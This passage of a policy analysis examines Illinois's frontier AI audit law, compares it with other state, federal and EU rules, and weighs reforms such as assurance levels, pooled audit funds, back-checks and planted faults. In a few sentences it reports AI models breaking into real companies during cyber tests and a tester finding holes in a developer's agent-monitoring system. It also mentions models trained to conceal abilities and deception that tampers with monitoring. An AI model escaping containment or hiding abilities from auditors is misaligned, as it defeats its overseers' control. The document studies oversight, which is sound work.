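Under these rules, auditors still want to be rehired, and the Act doesn't limit how long a developer may keep a lenient auditor. The developer also has a new reason to prefer leniency, because a report that it broke its framework is evidence of a violation for which the state can fine it. The auditor risks less, since the Act has no licence to revoke and no penalty for a careless audit, whereas even the old system in Gujarat let the regulator revoke auditors' certification.

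Publication rules make it harder to shop for a favourable report, because the developer can't legally withhold the official one, but it can still shop before the official audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems. That is sensible advice, but a developer could also use trial audits to learn which firm is most lenient. Suppose a framework is ambiguous and each auditor has a 50% chance of calling the developer's conduct a material deviation. If the developer tries three firms whose judgements are independent, there is an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one will find no material deviation. The developer could then hire that firm for the official audit.

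For now, developers may have few auditors to choose from. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects this requirement to narrow the field considerably, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An accounting firm might qualify by contracting with a few researchers, but they may have worked for the developer or own its shares.

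### What the state can read

Law firms disagree about what Illinois officials will receive. Cooley writes that the developer publishes a redacted version and gives the state "the audit report", which could suggest that the state gets the full text. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the state gets a copy on request. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Latham & Watkins, McDermott, and Levi and colleagues all say the developer sends a redacted report.

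The Act's text supports the last reading. The developer must send the redacted report without waiting for a request. Officials who ask for access get the report "with redactions", on the same grounds that apply to published documents: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

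The Act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one. A developer could volunteer it, or the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit. The duty to keep the full report would then be valuable. But officials would need a reason to sue, and the evidence for one might be in the redacted passages.

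An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), gave the state much more. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed it on 11 May and rewrote it eight days later in a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), whose audit rules became law.

| | Draft of 11 May | Draft of 19 May and final Act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | No rule | Demonstrated competence, no financial interest in the developer |
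| Auditor's fee | No rule | May not depend on the result |
| Failures the report must list | Any that the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| What officials see on request | Full report, except where federal law requires redactions | Report with the developer's permitted redactions |

The rewrite of Illinois's SB 315 made the auditor formally more independent and the report less useful to the state. The bill's history doesn't show who asked for either change. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later.

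The redactions the Act allows could remove a great deal. A developer could probably claim trade secret protection for much of what Anthropic cut from METR's November review. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, but officials who can't see the redacted text will find it hard to judge the justification.

### Following a plan and building a safe model

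Illinois's AI safety law requires an annual audit that isn't tied to a release, so a developer could launch several models between audits. No official has to approve the models either. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) incorrectly reported that the law forces companies to prove their systems are safe before the public can use them. The law firm Akerman describes the law's approach as transparency that leaves the judgement to the public, or "buyer beware".

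Suppose two developers each give outside testers three days with a new model. Developer A's framework promised ten days, while developer B's promised only to seek outside input where appropriate. The auditor reports a deviation by A and none by B, although their models may be equally dangerous. A may also have to pay a fine. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. A can weaken its promise before the next audit if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

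*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a similar criticism of existing frameworks. It quotes one commitment that a developer can't break: "we may also solicit external expert input". The centre supports the law anyway, and considers a modest audit reasonable while experts still disagree about how to measure safety.

The centre is mostly right that the audit checks compliance with a developer's own framework and doesn't evaluate the model or its safeguards, but this slightly understates the auditor's job. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section would therefore have to ask whether the developer's published claims about its models fit its internal evidence. This could be the most useful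 part of the audit, but it requires the same kind of expert judgement as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a cautious auditor may prefer to check whether the right documents exist.

Even a narrow compliance audit can find real problems. In 2026, Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check whether machines used in cyber tests could reach the internet. An auditor could have discovered Anthropic's failure by asking for records of the checks, but it would have counted as a deviation only if Anthropic's framework had promised a check before every test.

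### California, New York and the federal draft

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the same developers as the Illinois law and require similar frameworks. Latham & Watkins' comparison gives these differences:

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
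| Time to report a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins calls this requirement in California and New York a "self-described policy commitment", because the developer decides how much outside assessment to promise. A developer that breaks its promise may violate the law, but no independent person has to check whether the promise was kept.

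Illinois kept an audit requirement that two larger states, New York and California, had considered and dropped. NYU Stern's centre says that New York initially passed a similar requirement, then removed it after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. The removal may have come earlier, before the legislature passed version B of the bill in June 2025. *lawai research notes ii*, a memo comparing American bills with European rules, already treats that version as focused on transparency and describes a trend of removing audit mandates in both states.

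Illinois also faced opposition from the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or standard measures of safety. They had a point, since the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which nobody has yet written for frontier AI. NYU Stern's centre replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop standards and that the law will create demand for auditors. That seems plausible, but the first auditors will have much freedom to decide what counts as a good audit, and their clients will be the companies they audit.

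OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Both companies already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so they probably have to do less to comply than a competitor that does neither. Their support is therefore weak evidence about how demanding the audits will be.

The Illinois Act lets developers comply with a designated federal regime instead, provided that the regime includes independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. The draft of 11 May lacked this condition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the condition goes beyond those in the California and New York laws. Without it, a federal rule on incident reporting could have let developers avoid the audit.

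No licensing regime for AI auditors exists yet. DLA Piper describes the "Great American AI Act" as a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress. It would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. Developers would still choose their auditors, but an auditor that did poor work could presumably lose its licence, a risk auditors don't face in Illinois. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. The draft's prospects look uncertain, as Crowell & Moring thought federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

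### Outside evaluation in the European Union

European rules come closer to requiring tests of the models themselves. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this testing if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often while there are so few evaluators.

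The code also promises evaluators "appropriate" access, time and information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. It allows developers to follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

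- **Best practice:** evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built it.
- **State of the art:** they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, and get substantial background information.
- **More innovative:** they get full access to the internals, can retrain the model for testing, and receive comprehensive information.

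These definitions are the researchers' own and don't bind the European Commission. If the Commission accepted them, a developer could sometimes meet the code by giving outsiders early access that lets them do little more than an ordinary customer can. Testing time also varies widely. Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest evaluations in the researchers' survey last more than 20 working days.

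The EU can impose much larger penalties than Illinois. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The Commission's response to the break-ins during cyber tests may show how it intends to use these powers. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such testing from the law. If they are right, the EU could penalise a developer for skipping an outside evaluation before a release but not for a research test that attacked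 real companies. The exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market, so the lawyers' argument would be weaker for a model already on sale.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City required audits of AI before Illinois did. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

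The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. But American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so a published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue.

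For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The study doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. If 5% did, about 20 employers should have posted an audit, and 18 would be nearly full compliance. If half did, about 196 should have, and more than 90% of them failed to.

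There may also have been more audits than the few postings suggest. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies. An employer might commission an audit and then decide, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, that the law doesn't apply and it needn't publish the results. It might also stop using the tool after a bad result, so the audit would have worked but left no public record. Some reports may have been hard to find.

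A later review suggests that at least some of the silence was noncompliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% went to the wrong place. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software if no one has told them it screened them.

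Illinois should find it easier to notice a missing audit. It has a handful of companies to watch, the criteria are computing power and revenue, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. A developer could still dispute how much computing power it used, which outsiders can only estimate, but the best-known companies can hardly claim to be exempt. A published audit that is too lenient would be much harder to notice. In New York, the comptroller's office found the agency's errors by examining the same companies again, but the Illinois law doesn't require anyone to repeat any part of an auditor's work.

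## Which rules would make frontier AI audits more reliable?

Several groups of researchers have proposed stricter rules than those in Illinois. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or want more auditing, so their advice matches their interests. Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote the most detailed plan. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI, the institute behind the plan, as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal.

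### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence it justifies. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which needs more time and access than the one below.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
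| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Faults in whatever the auditor didn't sample; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models in full, and the right to examine any system or decision | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
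| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

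The two lowest levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the developer's word. An AAL-1 auditor runs tests for a few weeks and reports finding no evidence that the model can, for example, help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one the public uses. An Illinois auditor who only read documents would not reach even AAL-1, because that level includes testing the model.

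Stating an audit's level should make it harder for a developer to pass off a quick check as a thorough one, if readers know what the levels mean. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing the lowest level, or an auditor from being lenient. Brundage and colleagues insist only at AAL-3 that someone other than the developer pay the auditor.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the developer's offices with much the same access as its staff. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. A tester who could only send prompts to a model could not have looked for them. The paper proposes that embedded assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every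 quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluator would take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board.

Working in the office makes honest error less likely, but it may strengthen the social ties that can lead to capture.

### Shares, consulting and an overseer

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own some if they disclosed it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, favour a stricter rule that would exclude from the team anyone who directly owns such shares or whose immediate family does. The stricter rule is easier to trust but would exclude more experts, since former employees of private AI companies often can't sell their shares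 quickly.

An auditor can also depend too heavily on one client. Other professions commonly see a danger when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI audit firm with equal-sized clients would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, and 11 to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many large frontier developers willing to hire the same firm, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit. A firm could also stay under the limit by doing other kinds of work for clients other than the developers it audits.

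Auditors also have a conflict of interest when they consult for the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore forbid auditors from selling companies advice on how to fix the faults their audits find. This would rule out the kind of business NewsGuard does with chatbot makers.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to enforce such rules, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI version would be a non-profit, so that it could pay staff more than a government agency can, but a government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. To protect the overseer from capture, a significant share of its board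 would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members.

The PCAOB reported that 40% of the audits it inspected from 2022 had deficiencies, up for the second year in a row. Two decades of oversight hadn't eliminated poor work, but without the inspections nobody would know how common it was.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard for single evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and six other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, AEF-1 sets four minimum conditions:

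- **Access:** evaluators can at least put any question they like to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Computing power:** they have enough to explore, revise their tests and run them again.
- **Time:** they have long enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Autonomy:** they decide the scope and methods, and how to present the results.

AEF-1 also prohibits tying an evaluator's pay to the result and requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that funders and watchdogs check whether published evaluations meet AEF-1, including whether the evaluator disclosed its identity, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication.

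These conditions would expose some weak audit arrangements. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR and Redwood Research couldn't query the OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack they were investigating. In an ordinary evaluation, that would fall short of AEF-1's minimum access, though investigators of a past incident may need logs more than the model.

AEF-1 leaves the developer free to refuse access. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard assumes the evaluator already has enough access for someone to assess. It covers whether one evaluation met the conditions, and an evaluator could meet them all this year and lose its access the next. A standard on working conditions also can't show that the evaluator used the time and access well.

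### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes paying for audits from a common fund. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the auditors, and rotate them after a set period.

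At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits of a single developer. A fund this size would run out of qualified auditors before it ran out of money, so money is probably not the main constraint on AI auditing.

A voluntary fund shifts the conflict of interest from auditors to the fund's managers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If five developers contributed equally and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose 20% of its income. The risk of losing income would give the managers a reason to avoid harsh auditors, just as it now gives auditors a reason to avoid harsh verdicts.

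Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory for that reason. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992, and public companies must pay fees that support the PCAOB. By contrast, Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on the company for further funding.

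Under the proposed scheme, would-be auditors submit a plan for the work. A committee rejects inadequate plans and compares prices only among the rest. The developer can object to an auditor who has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a required qualification, but can't pick a replacement. The fund pays when the auditor reaches agreed milestones, whatever the findings. It pays no bonus for finding more faults, because a bonus would reward false alarms.

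In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment, central payment and back-checks together cut false passes by about 80%. Kalkar and colleagues' committee has more discretion than a random draw, so developers and auditors have more reason to lobby it. But a purely random draw could send a biologist to audit a company's defences against hackers. Drawing at random from the auditors qualified for each job would largely avoid both problems, if there are enough of them.

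Public evaluators don't need to charge fees. Brundage and colleagues write that the UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and they estimate that METR has between 21 and 50 employees. But a public evaluator can have other reasons to be lenient, because its government may want AI companies to invest in the country or may use their models. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts and salary caps can weaken a public overseer, and the same would apply to a public tester.

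A state can also give developers a way to hide bad results. Under an agreement between Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute, developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. This choice makes testing more attractive to developers but invites rating shopping.

Public testers can make tests harder to prepare for. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models in a sealed environment on data they haven't seen (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026). This guards against models that have learned the answers in training. The first tasks involve image analysis, so the programme doesn't yet test for dangerous abilities.

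A public institute can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten public institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 test of AI agents, but the records don't show that it ran a model. A small country that relies on such a test still depends on another government's work.

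### Licensed private verifiers

Some lawmakers want the government to license private auditors, as in the federal discussion draft. Kalkar and colleagues list several other schemes. SB 813, a California law of September 2026, lets a state agency designate verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Verifiers need the designation by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers.

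The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. Licensing lets the state exclude verifiers that lack the necessary skills and punish careless ones.

Licensing auditors doesn't remove the main conflict of interest if developers still choose among the licensed firms. A licence can make leniency more valuable, because a favourable report may then bring legal benefits. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits, which gives it a new reason to look for a lenient verifier.

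Immunity from lawsuits gives auditors less reason to be careful. The draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a careless audit would put a firm's licence at risk but not its money. There is a case for some protection because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, audit firms are much poorer than AI developers and may refuse to audit the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin them. The researchers would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would avoid rules that leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for the harm.

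### Insurers that audit what they insure

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a better reason than most to want an accurate audit. Koivula and Tlaie cite a German precedent in which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies. An AI insurer could similarly offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible audit.

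Boiler explosions are frequent and independent enough for insurers to learn from their losses. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen only once and affect every policyholder. Some insurers have already begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is more likely to work for ordinary failures in the use of AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

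An insurer also cares only about losses it has to pay. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, which makes it worth $100 million a year to society. If the policy pays at most $100 million, the safeguard is worth only $1 million a year to the insurer, which won't insist on it if that would drive away a customer worth more. Raising the policy limit or making developers liable for the full harm would narrow the gap, but no private insurer could cover the worst cases.

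Competition among insurers creates another problem, because a developer can buy from the one with the least demanding audit, at least until accidents make that insurer's policies too expensive. An insurer may also keep what it learns to itself unless the law requires publication, since the information helps it set prices.

### Repeating audits and planting faults

A pooled fund reduces what an auditor gains from leniency, while an overseer increases what it can lose. Neither has much effect if nobody can tell that the auditor was lenient. The condition for honesty is much like the one for rating agencies. If leniency is worth *B* to an auditor, mostly in future fees, and the overseer catches it with probability *q* and then costs the auditor *L* in fines and lost business, the auditor has reason to be honest if

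*qL* ≥ *B*.

If *B* is $2 million and *L* is $10 million, *q* must be at least 20%. If a pooled fund cut *B* to $500,000, 5% would be enough.

Back-checks are the usual way to raise *q*. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a second auditor the same access as the first and having it repeat the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would keep a protected reserve in the common fund for back-checks, so that neither the developers nor the original auditor could block them.

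Suppose the overseer has a second team repeat 30% of audits, and the second team finds 80% of the faults that a lenient auditor ignored. Then *q* is 24%, which is enough in the first example. But the overseer also has to show that the first auditor was lenient and didn't just reach a different honest judgement. If it can do that only half the time, *q* falls to 12%, and leniency leaves the auditor $800,000 better off on average. To raise *q* to 20%, the overseer would have to repeat half of all audits. For AAL-2 audits, this would add about $500,000 to the average cost of each.

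For AI audits, *q* may be lower still, because the truth may stay unknown. Suppose an auditor reports that a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, when the real chance may be 5%. Three years without a catastrophe would be 97% likely if the risk is 1% and 86% likely if it is 5%, so a good record barely helps show whether the auditor was right. Public redactions keep other experts from checking the reasoning, and a second auditor may share the first one's assumptions. If the developer replaces the model before anyone repeats the audit, repeating it may be impossible unless the rules require the developer to keep the old version and its logs.

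An overseer can test auditors by planting faults, even when the right answers in ordinary audits are unknown, because it knows what it planted. Forensic laboratories test their analysts with samples of known origin, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar tests for AI evaluators, hidden among their ordinary work where possible. An overseer could train a copy of a model to conceal a dangerous ability, or remove a record of a safety test from a set of documents, and see whether the auditor notices. It should also include some cases without faults, or an auditor could do well by reporting a fault every time.

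Measuring an auditor's skill takes many planted faults. An auditor who finds 14 out of 20 has caught 70% in the test, but their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted faults also only cover the kinds of faults that somebody has already thought of. If the developer has to help plant them, it can warn an auditor it likes.

### The price of stricter rules

The supply of auditors limits all of these proposals. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and public institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Rules on shareholdings exclude some of them, and back-checks need a second team for the same job. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers and letting people without accreditation do limited technical work. New people might also bring new ideas. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning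 that evaluators and developers share so many friends and views that the field risks becoming a "monoculture".

Involving more outsiders also means more people could leak a developer's secrets. Rotating auditors protects their independence, but after a few rotations several firms know how a developer trains its models. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before they join a competitor. But supervision lets the developer see what the evaluator is looking at.

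Audit fees are a modest burden for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The fee still favours the larger company, and developers' staff also have to spend time on the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small start-ups might not launch products at all if lawmakers extended the same audit to them. Licensing can similarly favour established auditors. Koivula and Tlaie would require auditors to have a track record in red-teaming, which a new firm can't have. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside grants for new entrants, but these help only if the fund then gives them work.

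Audits go out of date quickly. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a yearly audit that tests only the current model would miss five out of six. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion lapse automatically after an important change, and that software be used to detect such changes. But there is no agreed definition of an important change. If every small update cancels the audit, developers will either stop updating their models or no longer take the audit seriously.

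Tests also become less useful once developers know the questions. According to UK AISI, Canada's public institute argues for openness about an evaluation's aims and methods but would withhold sensitive test material, partly to prevent this. But this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a bad test.

A weak audit could be worse than none if it persuades customers or regulators to drop their own checks. Kalkar and colleagues would have auditors disclose in each public statement what they didn't examine, and would let them conclude that the evidence was insufficient. If people read past the headline, this rule is useful because without it, a developer that withholds information may get the same clean report as one with nothing to hide.

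### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) agrees with the reformers about several of the difficulties, including the shortage of qualified assessors, missing technical standards and the need for sustainable funding. It also reasonably argues that outside assessment can complement but not replace the work of a developer's own staff, who know its systems best, and none of the reformers proposes replacing that work.

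The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with Brundage and colleagues about who should control an audit. The forum describes outside assessments as something developers arrange "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to be useful, and would give assessors the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own methods and widen the scope if they find something worrying. An auditor often can't know in advance which information will matter, as the OpenAI investigators found when their first set of transcripts turned out to be incomplete. The forum's approach protects secrets better, but it leaves the developer to judge what the auditor needs.

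The forum represents companies that would pay for stricter audits and be affected by the results. Its report dates from August 2025, before AI models broke into real companies during tests. Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which goes well beyond the minimum.

### Which proposal addresses which failure?

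In this table, evasion means that a developer hides or changes something to get past the auditor. The last column rates the evidence that each proposal would make AI audits more accurate.

| Proposal | Error | Evasion | Conflict of interest | Capture | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper access (AAL-2 and above, work on site) | Reduces | Reduces, most at the top levels | Little effect below AAL-3 | May increase | Weak: a few short pilots found new faults |
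| AEF-1 | Reduces somewhat | Little effect | Discloses | Reduces somewhat | None yet on accuracy |
| Limits on shares and consulting | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces somewhat | Moderate, from company accounts |
| Overseer of auditors | Reduces | Little effect | Reduces somewhat | Reduces, if independent itself | Mixed, from company accounts |
| Compulsory fund that assigns auditors | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces strongly | Reduces, but may shift to the fund | Fairly strong, from one experiment on factories that also used back-checks |
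| Public evaluators | Depends on staff | Reduces, if they can demand access | Reduces | May shift to politics | Weak: comparisons of other industries |
| Licensed private verifiers | Reduces somewhat | Little effect | Little effect if developers choose | Reduces somewhat | None yet |
| Insurers | Reduces for common losses | Reduces somewhat | Reduces up to the policy limit | Reduces somewhat | Weak for catastrophes; historical for boilers |
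| Back-checks | Reduces | Reduces somewhat | Reduces | Reduces, if the second auditor is independent | Fairly strong for physical measurements, from the same experiment; weak for judgements |
| Planted faults | Measures and reduces | Tests whether auditors notice | Reduces, if auditors can't spot the test | Little effect | Indirect, from forensic laboratories |
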